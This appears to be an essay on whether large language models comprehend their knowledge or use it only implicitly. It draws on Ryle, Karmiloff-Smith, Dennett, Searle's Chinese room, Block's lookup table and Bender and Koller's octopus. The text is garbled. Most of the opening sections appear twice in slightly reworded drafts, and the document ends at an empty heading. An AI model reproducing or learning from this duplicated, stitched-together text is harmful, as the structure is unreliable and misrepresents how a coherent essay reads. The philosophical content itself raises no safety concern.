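# Do Large Language Models Comprehend What They Know, or Only Use It Implicitly?

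## What it means to know something implicitly or explicitly

Large language models (LLMs) are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of text, and usually trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. They answer factual and reasoning questions well, but researchers disagree about why. Some hold that the models grasp the concepts they write about, and others that the models rely on regularities they cannot state, apply consistently or reason from. The dispute borrows the distinction between implicit and explicit knowledge, which philosophers and psychologists first drew for humans.

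Implicit knowledge shapes what its holder does, but the holder cannot state it or reason from it. The usual example is knowing how to ride a bicycle. Explicit knowledge is knowledge that its holder can state, apply on purpose and combine with other knowledge. In this debate, comprehension means grasping a concept well enough to do all of this consistently. Philosophers commonly add that explicit knowledge is accessible to consciousness, as Drayson explains in *The psychology of implicit knowledge*. The debate about LLMs can mostly set that condition aside, because a tester can check whether a model states and follows a rule without first deciding whether the model is conscious.

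### How a language model is trained, and where its knowledge could be

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes two stages of training. During pretraining, the network processes text from a collection that often contains trillions of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. The resulting model continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. During posttraining, developers train it on sample requests with good responses, and then on responses that people have ranked. Developers of reasoning models add a further step, mostly reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a reward for a correct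 answer after writing out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought.

When a large language model gives the boiling point of ethanol, the information could have come from its weights, which training fixed and which stay the same from one conversation to the next. It could also have come from a document the user pasted into the prompt, or from a line the model wrote earlier in its chain of thought. In each case, the answer passes through the activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes a given input. To find out what a model learned in training, a tester therefore has to keep the answer out of the prompt.

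Chain of thought complicates the distinction between implicit and explicit knowledge, because everything a model writes becomes part of its input for the next token. Information that was only in the weights can become a sentence that the network then processes. Whether the model has then come to know that information explicitly depends on what "explicitly" means, and people on both sides of the debate use "implicitly" in at least three senses.

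### Three senses of "implicit"

Sometimes "implicit" means only that the knowledge is in the weights and nobody has written it out. *Neural network models of language acquisition and processing*, by Frank, Monaghan and Tsoukala, applies a version of this to the older and much smaller networks that psychologists built to model language learning. It says that such a network's knowledge is know-how because it exists in the connection weights, and that the network therefore has no way to assess what it knows. An LLM's knowledge is also in its weights, but an LLM that has learned from its training text that Paris is the capital of France will answer correctly when asked. If storage in weights made knowledge implicit in any sense that mattered, this fact would be implicit, and so presumably would everything a person remembers, since brains don't store written sentences either. Millière and Buckner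 warn against a related mistake they call the redescription fallacy, in which people infer that a model only predicts tokens because developers pretrained it to do that.

Psychologists usually call knowledge implicit when a person uses it but cannot report it. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, wrote in the 1960s that we can know more than we can tell. He had skilled practice in mind. A cook turning a fried egg, for example, attends to the feel of the spatula in ways that no recipe records. Language is the other standard case. Dienes, in *The role of implicit and explicit knowledge in understanding mathematics*, gives the grammar of our native language as an example of a complex structure that people learn without being able to say what they have learned.

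The psychologist Arthur Reber showed people strings of letters that followed a hidden grammar. They could then judge whether new strings followed it with better than chance accuracy, though they could not state its rules. David Shanks and Mark St. John later objected that these people might have learned something simpler, such as which pairs of letters were common, and might have reported it if asked about pairs. A language model's failure to state a rule likewise shows little if the model was not using that rule.

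In a third sense, knowledge is implicit when no distinct state inside the system stands for it. The stock example is a chess program that the philosopher Daniel Dennett described in the 1970s. A rival programmer complained that it "thinks it should get its queen out early", and opponents could count on chasing its queen around the board, but nothing in the program amounted to an instruction to bring the queen out. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, describes two ways this could happen. The program might favour aggressive moves but consider its weakest pieces first, moving on to stronger ones only when it finds no acceptable move. Since few opening moves with minor pieces are aggressive, the search would reach the queen much too soon. Or the cause could lie partly outside the program, if its poor attempts to control the centre let good opponents force the queen out.

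Cummins then takes a case that looks more like knowledge, in which the program does contain the instruction to deploy the queen early. He still denies that the program believes it should. It executes the rule in roughly the way a rubber band executes the rule "if pulled, stretch". It does represent the positions of the pieces, because it stores them and can use them as premises, whereas the queen rule is not available to it for reasoning or for revision in the light of evidence. The rule may well be written on a disk, but the system that reads it there is the interpreter running the chess program. (Martin Davies's notion of tacit knowledge, which a later section takes up, is stricter than Dennett's case and asks for one common cause behind a family of behaviours.)

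Knowledge can be explicit in one of these senses and implicit in the other. Drayson describes theories on which the mind represents the rules of grammar in a subsystem that the rest of the mind cannot consult, so a speaker cannot report them. A chess player, on the other hand, can learn from a coach that she brings her queen out early and then report it, although no rule to that effect ever guided her play. So evidence that a model has an internal state for a concept does not show that the model can report the concept, and a failure to report it does not show that the state is missing. Drayson adds that the everyday distinction between implicit and explicit may not match any single division in the underlying mechanisms, and that in neural networks it is hard even to separate the format of stored information from the way the network processes it.

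Two theories treat explicitness as a matter of degree. In *When is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990), the cognitive scientist Kirsh proposes that explicitness depends on how much computation a system needs to get at the information, with truly explicit information available in a constant, short time. For example, the expression "the cube root of 125" specifies the number 5 without displaying it, and working out the root makes it explicit. Explicitness is therefore relative to the system, since a person who has memorised the cubes up to 1,000 has nothing to work out. *Explicitness with psychological ground* also keeps some requirements on structure. Applied to an LLM, Kirsh's measure would rank a fact that the model gives at once as more explicit than one it reaches only after a page of written reasoning. It would also count the written reasoning as making the information more explicit.

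In a theory published in 1999, Zoltan Dienes and Josef Perner ask which parts of a piece of knowledge a person represents. Someone who knows they are seeing a cat could represent the property of being a cat, the particular animal that has it, the fact that the animal is a cat, and the fact that they know this. Each of these can be explicit while the later ones remain implicit. For example, a word that flashes on a screen too briefly for anyone to notice can still speed up the recognition of related words. On their account, the viewer represents the word's meaning but not the fact that the word has just appeared, and so cannot report it. A language model might likewise represent that Paris is the capital of France without representing that it knows this.

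### Knowing how, knowing that, and two ways to fall short

In the 1940s, Gilbert Ryle drew an older philosophical version of this distinction, between knowing how to do something and knowing that something is the case. He was attacking the idea that acting intelligently always means first consulting a rule and then obeying it. He pointed out that consulting a rule is itself something people can do well or badly, so if doing anything well required consulting a rule first, nobody could ever begin. He also saw that a person can have either kind of knowledge without the other. We would say that a boy knows how to play chess if he regularly makes permitted moves and objects to forbidden ones, even if he cannot recite the rules, but not if reciting them is all he can do.

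A person can know the rule for ordering English adjectives implicitly without knowing it explicitly, or explicitly without knowing it implicitly. Native speakers say "a small old wooden boat" and would not say "a wooden old small boat", but most can explain only that the second sounds wrong. Textbooks for foreign learners teach that opinion comes first, then size, age, shape, colour, origin and material. A student can memorise that list, write it out correctly in an examination, and still write "a leather brown big bag" in an essay.

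The speaker uses the rule but cannot state it, while the student states it but does not use it, at least not in that essay. The two conditions differ in kind rather than degree, because they call for different remedies. The speaker needs someone to point out a pattern in what she already does, whereas the student needs practice, or perhaps needs to find out what the word "origin" covers in the list. Cummins draws the same contrast in general terms when he says that executing a rule is not the same as knowing it, and that knowing a rule is not enough to execute it.

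### Knowledge "in" a system and knowledge "to" it

The developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith spent much of her career studying how people get from using a rule to having it available for thought. She proposed that they do so through representational redescription, the process by which information in a cognitive system becomes progressively explicit knowledge to that system (Karmiloff-Smith, 1994, *Précis of Beyond modularity*).

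McClelland (2021), in *Representational Redescription*, retells one of Karmiloff-Smith's examples. In French, "un mouchoir" can mean either "a handkerchief" or "one handkerchief". Young children at first use it correctly for both. Later, some start to mark the difference by saying "un de mouchoir" for exactly one, which is wrong. Later still, they drop the extra word and sound as they did at the start. Karmiloff-Smith held that the correct usage now rests on different representations, which the child can access and use to plan what to say. Two points in her account matter for language models. Identical correct behaviour can come from quite different internal states, and success triggers redescription, so children rework a phrase they already use correctly.

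In 1993 Karmiloff-Smith and the philosopher Andy Clark applied this to the neural networks of the day in *The Cognizer's Innards*. They wrote that a simple network that has learned a task has knowledge "in the system" that is "not yet knowledge to the system". Its knowledge of a domain is so interwoven in its connections that it cannot extract one part and use it elsewhere. Such a network stops learning once it performs well, whereas a child at that point begins to redescribe what they know. Karmiloff-Smith and Clark left open whether a better kind of network could redescribe its knowledge or would need an added system of symbols.

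Clark and Karmiloff-Smith's evidence can be read another way, though. In *Cognizers' Innards and Connectionist Nets*, Abrahamsen (1993) considers a task in which an experimenter asks children to draw a man who does not exist. A child whose drawing has become one smooth routine may at first manage only to leave off a leg, and later may swap an arm and a leg. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith would say that the child has built new and more explicit representations of the drawing procedure. Abrahamsen replies that the child always had the concepts of arm and leg and has gained a new process for applying them to the procedure. The data are consistent with both accounts, but she notes a difficulty for her own. A new general process ought to appear in every domain at once, while Karmiloff-Smith found that children progress domain by domain. On both accounts, the older child can vary a skill on purpose.

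McClelland, who built some of the networks that Clark and Karmiloff-Smith criticised, agreed almost thirty years later that standard networks do not represent or manipulate their own knowledge. He pointed to work by Andrew Lampinen in which one network's activations specified the connection weights of another. Lampinen trained the system to turn the pattern for winning a game into the pattern for losing it, and it then did so for games on which it had not practised the change. This gave the system a form of access to knowledge that would otherwise be held only in its weights. Unlike the children Karmiloff-Smith studied, however, the network did not start this process itself; Lampinen arranged it.

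In *Learning and Labeling*, a commentary on Clark and Karmiloff-Smith, Dennett (1993) compared the simple network to a newly hatched cuckoo, which pushes the other eggs out of the nest without understanding why, though the reason is clear to a biologist. He later called this "competence without comprehension", a phrase he used widely and discussed most fully in a 2017 book. For example, evolution produces well-designed animals without understanding anything, and a calculating machine adds without knowing what a number is. Dennett thought that comprehension comes in degrees and is built out of such competences. His phrase therefore describes a possibility, and someone who applies it to an LLM still has to show that the LLM lacks comprehension.

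Dennett suggested that language helps children get beyond the cuckoo's condition. A toddler who has often heard "Hot! Don't touch the stove!" may begin to say it to herself near the stove, with little idea of what the words mean. The sounds become familiar, gather other associations, and in time turn into concepts that she can examine and compare. Dennett offered this as speculation and admitted that inborn tendencies might matter more. His account is still relevant to language models because it includes a stage when a speaker produces the right words in the right place before understanding them. An LLM has had little except words from the beginning, so its ability to state a rule is weaker evidence that it understands the rule than it would be for one of Clark and Karmiloff-Smith's 1993 networks, which had no words for what they knew.

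### The abilities to test

If explicit knowledge is knowledge that one can state, apply on purpose and combine with other knowledge, no single question can establish that someone has it. The adjective rule shows which abilities a tester has to check separately.

Use, which the speaker has and the student lacks, is the simplest of them. Researchers can measure it in a language model without asking the model to judge grammar. Millière and Buckner describe the standard method, which is to give the model the opening "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities it assigns to "are" and "is". A model that only matched the verb to the nearest noun would give "is" the higher probability.

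Stating a rule means giving the rule itself, or at least identifying the feature of the case that decided the answer. The problem Shanks and St. John raised applies here too, because a model could follow a different rule from the one the tester has in mind, and could describe either one.

We can test whether someone has learned a rule or only remembers examples by giving them new cases. If we tell the native speaker that "dravic" is a kind of baked clay, she will say "a small dravic cup", not "a dravic small cup". She has never met the word before, so she cannot be repeating a phrase. Similarly, Millière and Buckner report that networks trained only on text where the subject and verb were adjacent still made them agree when many words separated them. The speaker passes this test without being able to state the rule, so applying knowledge to new cases does not by itself make it explicit.

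By transfer to new forms I mean what happens when the same knowledge has to serve in a different shape.

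## What it means to know something implicitly or explicitly

Large language models (LLMs) are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of text, and usually trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. They answer factual and reasoning questions well, but researchers disagree about why. Some hold that the models understand the concepts they write about, and others that the models exploit regularities they cannot state, apply consistently or reason from. Researchers frame this dispute using the distinction between implicit and explicit knowledge, which philosophers and psychologists first drew for humans.

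Implicit knowledge shapes what its holder does, although the holder cannot state it or reason from it. The usual example is knowing how to ride a bicycle. The holder of explicit knowledge can state it, apply it on purpose and combine it with other knowledge. In this debate, comprehending a concept means grasping it well enough to do all of this consistently. Drayson adds in *The psychology of implicit knowledge* that explicit knowledge is accessible to consciousness. The debate about LLMs can mostly set that condition aside, because testing whether a model states a rule and follows it doesn't require first deciding whether the model is conscious.

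### How a language model is trained, and where its knowledge could be

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes two stages of training. During pretraining, the network processes text from a collection that often runs to trillions of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. The resulting model continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. During posttraining, developers train it on sample requests with good responses, and then on responses that people have ranked. The makers of reasoning models add a further step, mostly reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers that the model reaches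 after writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought.

When such a model gives the boiling point of ethanol, the information could come from its weights, which are fixed in training and stay the same from one conversation to the next. It could also come from a document the user pasted into the prompt, or from an earlier line in the model's chain of thought. In each case, the answer passes through the activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes a particular input. A tester who wants to know what a model learned in training therefore has to keep the answer out of the prompt.

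Chain of thought complicates the distinction between implicit and explicit knowledge, because everything a model writes becomes part of its input for the next token. A model can write out information that was previously only in its weights, then process it as text. Whether the model then knows that information explicitly depends on what "explicitly" means, and people on both sides of the debate use "implicitly" in at least three senses.

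### Three senses of "implicit"

Sometimes "implicit" means only that the knowledge is in the weights and nobody has written it out. In *Neural network models of language acquisition and processing*, Frank, Monaghan and Tsoukala apply a version of this to the older and much smaller networks that psychologists built to model language learning. They write that because such a network's knowledge exists in its connection weights, the knowledge is know-how and the network cannot assess what it knows. An LLM's knowledge is in its weights too, but an LLM that has learned from its training text that Paris is the capital of France will output that fact when asked. If storage in weights made knowledge implicit in any sense that mattered, this fact would be implicit, and so presumably would everything a person remembers, since brains do not store written sentences either. Millière and Buckner warn against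 a related mistake, which they call the redescription fallacy, of inferring from a model's pretraining on token prediction that predicting tokens is all it does.

Psychologists usually call knowledge implicit when a person uses it but cannot report it. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, wrote in the 1960s that we can know more than we can tell. He was thinking of skilled practice, such as when a cook turning a fried egg attends to the feel of the spatula in ways that no recipe records. Language is the other standard example. Dienes's *The role of implicit and explicit knowledge in understanding mathematics* describes the grammar of our native language as a complex structure that we learn without being able to say what we have learned.

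In laboratory work on this kind of learning, the psychologist Arthur Reber showed people strings of letters generated by a hidden grammar. Afterwards they could sort new strings into permitted and forbidden ones at better than chance, though they could not state the grammar's rules. David Shanks and Mark St. John later objected that these people might have learned something simpler, such as which pairs of letters were common, and might have reported it if asked about pairs. The objection also matters for tests of language models, because failure to report a rule is little evidence of implicit knowledge if the subject was not using that rule.

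In a third sense, knowledge is implicit when no distinct state inside the system stands for it. The stock example is a chess program that the philosopher Daniel Dennett described in the 1970s. The designer of a rival program complained that it "thinks it should get its queen out early". Opponents could count on chasing its queen around the board, yet nothing in the program amounted to an instruction to bring the queen out. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, explains how this could happen. The program might consider its weakest pieces first, move on to stronger ones only when it finds no acceptable move, and score aggressive moves more highly. Few opening moves with minor pieces are aggressive, so the search would reach the queen much too soon. The fault could also lie partly outside the program, if its poor attempts to control the centre let good opponents force the queen out.

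Cummins then takes a case that looks more like knowledge, in which the program does contain the instruction to deploy the queen early. He still denies that the program believes it should. It executes the rule in roughly the way a rubber band executes the rule "if pulled, stretch". It does represent the positions of the pieces, because it stores them and can use them as premises, whereas the queen rule is not available to it for reasoning or for revision in the light of evidence. The rule may well be on a disk, but the system that reads it there is the interpreter running the chess program. (Martin Davies's notion of tacit knowledge is stricter than Dennett's case and asks for one common cause behind a family of behaviours.)

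Knowledge can be explicit in one of these senses and implicit in another. Drayson describes theories on which the mind represents the rules of grammar in a subsystem that the rest of the mind cannot consult, so speakers cannot report them. Similarly, a model may fail to report a concept even though it has an internal state for it. A chess player, on the other hand, can learn from a coach that she brings her queen out early and can report it from then on, although no such rule ever guided her play. Drayson adds that the everyday distinction between implicit and explicit may not match any single division in the underlying mechanisms, and that in neural networks it is hard even to separate the format of stored information from the way the network processes it.

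Two theories treat explicitness as a matter of degree. In *When is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990), the cognitive scientist Kirsh gives the example of "the cube root of 125", which specifies the number 5 without displaying it. Working out the root makes the number explicit. Kirsh ties explicitness to how much computation a system needs to get at the information. Explicitness therefore depends on the system, since a person who has memorised the cubes up to 1,000 has nothing to work out. *Explicitness with psychological ground* also keeps some requirements on structure. By Kirsh's measure, a fact that an LLM gives at once would be more explicit than one it reaches only after a page of written reasoning, and writing out that reasoning would make the second fact more explicit.

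In a 1999 theory, Zoltan Dienes and Josef Perner ask which parts of a piece of knowledge a person represents explicitly. Someone who knows he is looking at a cat could represent the property of being a cat, the particular animal that has it, the fact that the animal is a cat, and the fact that he knows this. He can also represent only the property explicitly and leave the rest implicit. A word that flashes on a screen too briefly for anyone to notice can still speed up the recognition of related words. On their account, the viewer represents the word's meaning but not the fact that the word has just appeared, and so cannot report it. Similarly, a model might represent that Paris is the capital of France without representing that it knows this.

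### Knowing how, knowing that, and two ways to fall short

In the 1940s, Gilbert Ryle drew an older, philosophical version of the distinction, between knowing how to do something and knowing that something is the case. He was attacking the idea that intelligent action always means first consulting a rule and then obeying it. He pointed out that people can also consult a rule well or badly, so if doing a thing well always required consulting a rule first, nobody could ever begin. He also saw that each kind of knowledge can occur without the other. We would say that a boy knows how to play chess if he regularly makes permitted moves and objects to forbidden ones, even if he cannot recite the rules, but not if reciting them is all he can do.

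People can follow the rule for English adjective order without being able to state it, and the reverse also happens. A native speaker says "a small old wooden boat" and would hardly ever say "a wooden old small boat", but most can explain why only by saying that the second sounds wrong. Textbooks for foreign learners give the order as opinion, size, age, shape, colour, origin and material. A student can memorise that list and reproduce it correctly in an exam, yet still write "a leather brown big bag" in an essay.

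The speaker uses the rule but cannot state it, while the student states it but does not use it, at least in that essay. The two conditions call for different remedies, so the student's is not a milder form of the speaker's. The speaker needs someone to point out a pattern in what she already does. The student needs practice, or perhaps needs to find out what the word "origin" covers in the list. Cummins draws the same contrast in general terms, saying that executing a rule does not amount to knowing it and that knowing a rule is not enough to execute it.

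### Knowledge "in" a system and knowledge "to" it

The developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith spent much of her career studying how a person goes from using a rule to being able to think about it. She proposed that this happens through representational redescription, which *Précis of Beyond modularity* (Karmiloff-Smith, 1994) defines as the process by which information in a cognitive system gradually becomes explicit knowledge to that system.

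McClelland (2021), in *Representational Redescription*, retells one of Karmiloff-Smith's examples. In French, "un mouchoir" can mean either "a handkerchief" or "one handkerchief". Young children use such phrases correctly at first. Later, a child may start to mark the difference by wrongly saying "un de mouchoir" for exactly one. The child eventually drops the extra word and sounds just as before. Karmiloff-Smith held that the correct usage now rests on different representations, which the child can access and use to plan what to say. If she was right, identical correct behaviour can come from quite different internal states. She also held that success, not error, triggers this redescription, so children rework phrases they already get right.

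In 1993 Karmiloff-Smith and the philosopher Andy Clark applied this idea to the neural networks of the day in *The Cognizer's Innards*. They wrote that a simple network that has learned a task has knowledge "in the system" that is "not yet knowledge to the system". What it knows about a domain is so interwoven in its connections that it cannot separate out one part and use it elsewhere. Such a network stops learning once it performs well, which is when a child begins to redescribe what it knows. They left open whether a better kind of network could do the same or whether researchers would have to add a system of symbols.

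Clark and Karmiloff-Smith's evidence can be read another way, though. Abrahamsen (1993), in *Cognizers' Innards and Connectionist Nets*, considers a task in which an experimenter asks a child to draw a man who does not exist. A child whose drawing has become one smooth routine may at first manage only to leave off a leg, and later may swap an arm and a leg. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith would say that the child has built new and more explicit representations of the drawing procedure. Abrahamsen replies that the child could have had the concepts of arm and leg all along and gained a new process for applying them to the procedure. The data do not settle which account is right, and she notes a difficulty for her own: a new general process should change every domain at once, while Karmiloff-Smith described children as progressing domain by domain. On both accounts, the older child can vary a skill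 on purpose.

Almost thirty years later, McClelland, who had built one of the networks that Clark and Karmiloff-Smith discussed, accepted their main point that standard networks do not explicitly represent or manipulate their own knowledge. He pointed to work by Andrew Lampinen in which a pattern of activation specified the connection weights of another network. Lampinen trained the system to turn the pattern for winning a game into the pattern for losing it, and it then did so for games on which it had not practised the change. This gave the system a form of access to knowledge that would otherwise be inaccessible in the weights. But Lampinen arranged the process, whereas Karmiloff-Smith believed that children start it themselves.

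In *Learning and Labeling*, a commentary on Clark and Karmiloff-Smith, Dennett (1993) compared the simple network to a newly hatched cuckoo, which pushes the other eggs out of the nest without understanding the reason, though a biologist does. Dennett later called this "competence without comprehension" and used the phrase widely, most fully in a 2017 book. A calculating machine, for instance, adds without knowing what a number is. Dennett thought that comprehension comes in degrees and is itself built out of such competences. His phrase therefore describes a possibility, and anyone who applies it to an LLM still has to show that the LLM lacks comprehension.

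Dennett suggested that language takes children beyond the cuckoo's implicit knowledge. A toddler who has often heard "Hot! Don't touch the stove!" may begin to say it to herself near the stove, with little idea of what the words mean. The sounds become familiar, gain other associations, and in time turn into concepts she can examine and compare. Dennett offered this as speculation and allowed that inborn tendencies might also contribute. His account is relevant to language models because it includes a stage at which a speaker produces the right words in the right place before understanding them. The networks that Clark and Karmiloff-Smith discussed could not describe what they had learned. An LLM learns from descriptions in the first place, so its ability to produce a sentence about a rule is weaker evidence of explicit knowledge than the same ability would have been in one of those networks.

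### The abilities to test

If explicit knowledge means knowledge one can state, apply on purpose and combine with other knowledge, no single question can establish it. The adjective rule shows which abilities a tester has to check separately.

The simplest of these is the ability to use a grammatical rule, which the speaker has and the student lacks. Researchers can measure it in a language model without asking the model about grammar. Millière and Buckner describe the standard method, which is to give the model the opening "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities it assigns to "are" and "is". A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun, "cabinet", would assign "is" the higher probability.

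Stating knowledge means giving the rule, or at least identifying the feature of the case that decided the answer. The problem that Shanks and St. John raised applies here too, because a model could be following a different rule from the one the tester has in mind.

If someone can apply a rule to new cases, they have learned more than a set of examples. If we tell the native speaker that "dravic" is an invented name for a kind of baked clay, she will say "a small dravic cup" and not "a dravic small cup". She has never met the word before, so she cannot be repeating a phrase. Similarly, Millière and Buckner report that networks that had seen only sentences with the subject and verb side by side still made the two agree when many words stood between them. But the speaker can apply the rule to a new word without being able to state it, so success on new cases does not by itself make knowledge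 explicit.

Using the knowledge in a new form is harder. The student learned the list of adjective types in order, from opinion to material. He may not be able to name the type just before material, correct someone else's sentence and explain which word has to move, or write a page in an imaginary dialect that reverses the order. Each task requires the same information in a form he did not practise, and the last resembles drawing a man who does not exist.

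A definition on its own is weak evidence. Textbooks and encyclopedias often repeat the definitions of well-known concepts, and a network that has learned to continue text can produce them the way the toddler produces her warning about the stove. Reciting a definition would then be a case of know-how, namely knowing how to produce a familiar string of words. Millière and Buckner make the general point by distinguishing performance from competence. A model can give right answers because its training text contained them, or because some superficial cue happens to go with the right answer. Nor does a failure prove that the model lacks the ability, since the failure can have unrelated causes. The student with the leather bag may have been tired. But tiredness is a poor explanation if he makes the same mistake in essay after essay while reciting the list correctly each time.

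### How divided researchers have been

In 2022, some months before the release of ChatGPT, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed 480 researchers who work on language processing. Of these, 51 percent agreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand natural language in some non-trivial sense. The figure is dated because models are now far more capable, but in 2026 Millière and Buckner still found the two sides "starkly polarized", which they attributed partly to authors using words such as "understanding" in different ways. The survey question had the same weakness, since respondents had to decide for themselves what a non-trivial sense would be.

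## The case that models use knowledge without comprehending it

Around 1980, when people still wrote the rules of language programs by hand, the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block argued that a machine could handle language well without understanding it. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published a new argument in 2020, about systems that learn from text. Searle, Bender and Koller concluded that certain kinds of system cannot understand language. Block concluded only that good answers do not prove understanding, a weaker claim that is much harder to dispute.

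### The Chinese room

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) responded to work by Roger Schank, whose program answered questions about short stories. Enthusiasts claimed that the program literally understood the stories and that it explained how people understand them. Searle rejected both claims. He proposed testing any theory of the mind by imagining what it would be like if one's own mind worked that way.

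Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines that he is locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He then receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first, and later a third batch, with rules for passing certain symbols back out. The people outside call the second batch a story, the third batch questions, and the symbols he passes out answers, but he doesn't know this. The rules are so good that his answers look like those of a native speaker, yet he doesn't understand a word. He has everything a program gives a computer, namely rules for handling symbols by their shape. Searle concludes that no computer understands Chinese merely by running a program.

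Searle later reduced the Chinese room argument to three premises: programs are purely formal, minds have contents that are about things, and manipulating forms is not enough to produce such contents. If they are true, running a program is never enough for having a mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes the target as any digital computer, "now or in the future". To apply the argument to an LLM, we can imagine Searle using the model's weights to calculate its outputs by hand.

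The most familiar objection is the systems reply, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* lists first. According to this reply, Searle in his room corresponds to a computer's processor, and nobody claims that the processor understands Chinese. If anything does, it is the whole system, including the rules and the stored symbols. Searle answered that he could memorise all of it and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese.

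Searle's answer assumes that people have access to everything that goes on inside them. But Drayson describes theories on which a subsystem of the mind contains rules of grammar that the speaker cannot report. Similarly, the man who memorised the program could answer questions about a story in excellent Chinese and, when asked in English, have no idea what the story was about. He seems to have two sets of abilities, and we can't tell from his ignorance in English whether the Chinese set involves understanding. The systems reply shows that the man's experience is the wrong evidence, but not that his Chinese abilities involve understanding.

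The intuition that nothing in the room understands is also open to doubt. OpenAI's GPT-3, published in 2020, had 175 billion weights, and producing one token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition for each weight. At one operation per second, Searle would need about eleven thousand years per token. His logic does not depend on speed, but we may not be able to imagine such a process well enough to judge what it lacks.

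### Block's lookup table

Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes a machine that leaves much less room for doubt. Suppose a judge and a machine exchange typed messages for an hour. Only a finite number of conversations can be typed in that time, and Block imagines that programmers list every one in which the machine's side makes sense. Each time the judge types a message, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with everything typed so far and types the next line.

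Block imagined a machine that picks its replies from a list written by programmers. It would pass any hour-long test of conversation, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers did all the thinking when they wrote the list. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how a system produces it. Searle accepted that a machine could think, since he counted people as machines, but he denied that running a program could ever be enough. Block left open the possibility that running the right kind of program might be enough. On Block's view, then, looking inside a computer could help us judge whether it is intelligent, whereas Searle's argument implies that we would find only more symbols.

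Nobody could build Block's machine, which would have to store every sensible conversation in advance. If a speaker had just ten sensible choices at each word, there would be 10^1000 conversations of a thousand words, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. An LLM can't work by storing every conversation either. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) lists the size of GPT-3's training data as 570 gigabytes. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up 350 gigabytes, which is too small to store that text uncompressed, so it has to rely on patterns that many texts share. Some of those patterns could still be shallow, and a model might have memorised its answers to the most common questions while computing others. Block's machine therefore shows that correct answers are not sufficient for comprehension, but it doesn't show that LLMs lack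 comprehension.

### The octopus

Bender and Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on form "has a priori no way to learn meaning". They defined form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page, bytes or movements of the mouth. They defined meaning as the relation between a form and something outside language, above all what the speaker intends to communicate. They represented this relation as a set of pairs, each containing an expression and a communicative intent, and described understanding as working out the intent from the expression. A text corpus contains only the expressions, and the same expressions could go with many different intents, so in their view no amount of text determines which pairing is right.

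In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O has never seen the islands and knows no English, but is extremely good at finding statistical patterns. In time O learns to predict how B will reply to A, and notices which words occur in similar places. One day O cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

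This works for a while because A and B mostly chat, and friendly conversation seldom depends on exact facts about the world. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks how B's turned out. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to and can't build anything, so O sends the kind of praise that B used to send. A may be satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has some sticks and begs for a way to turn them into a weapon. Bender and Koller say that O cannot help because the task requires connecting words to things, reasoning and invention.

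They also tried examples on GPT-2, a leading model of the time. It gave no useful advice about the bear and could not reliably complete "Three plus five equals". They wrote that such sums were beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM".

Their prediction about arithmetic was already wrong when the paper appeared at a conference that July. GPT-3, which had learned from text alone, could add two-digit numbers almost perfectly after a few worked examples in the prompt. Today's chatbots can also handle the bear problem. They tell A not to run and to hold up the sticks so that she looks larger, and they explain how to lash a sharp stone to one of them if she has time. They can even suggest changes to a catapult that a user has just invented.

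Two of Bender and Koller's other examples are harder to judge. In one, a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, but on no inputs or outputs, is asked to predict what a program will print. In 2024 Alex Gu and colleagues reported in *CRUXEval* that GPT-4, writing out its reasoning, correctly predicted the output of short Python functions 81 percent of the time. Models have improved a great deal since, but their training data also includes many explanations of code and records of what programs printed, so they don't meet Bender and Koller's conditions. In the other example, a model trained on text and photographs separately is asked how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Current models can answer such questions, but their developers trained them on images paired with text, and Bender and Koller had accepted that a system could learn some meaning from data of that kind.

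This qualification limits how far the octopus argument applies to current models, because developers now train them on images and on people's rankings of their answers, as well as on text. Training on images would not have changed Searle's view. When critics suggested putting the program in a robot with a camera, he replied that the man in the room would just receive more symbols, without knowing that they came from a camera. Bender and Koller's argument, by contrast, depends on what a system learned from.

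The octopus argument combines a prediction about performance with a definition of meaning. The prediction was that certain tasks would defeat a system trained only on text, and LLMs' success at arithmetic disproved it. The bear result also counts against it, although an LLM has probably read wilderness safety leaflets, while O had read only two people's messages. No performance could disprove the definition. If meaning is a relation to communicative intent, someone can always say that the reader supplied the meaning of a successful answer, as Bender and Koller said of O's praise for the catapult. Performance can't disprove the Chinese room argument either, because Searle assumes perfect answers from the start.

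Bender and Koller predicted that O would fail to help A with the bear because O had not learned meaning. If a model that has not learned meaning gives A good advice, then the task did not require meaning in their sense. Someone could keep their definition after the prediction has failed, and still care whether the model means anything by its words, but the answer would tell us little about what the model can do.

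### Whether a model's words refer to anything

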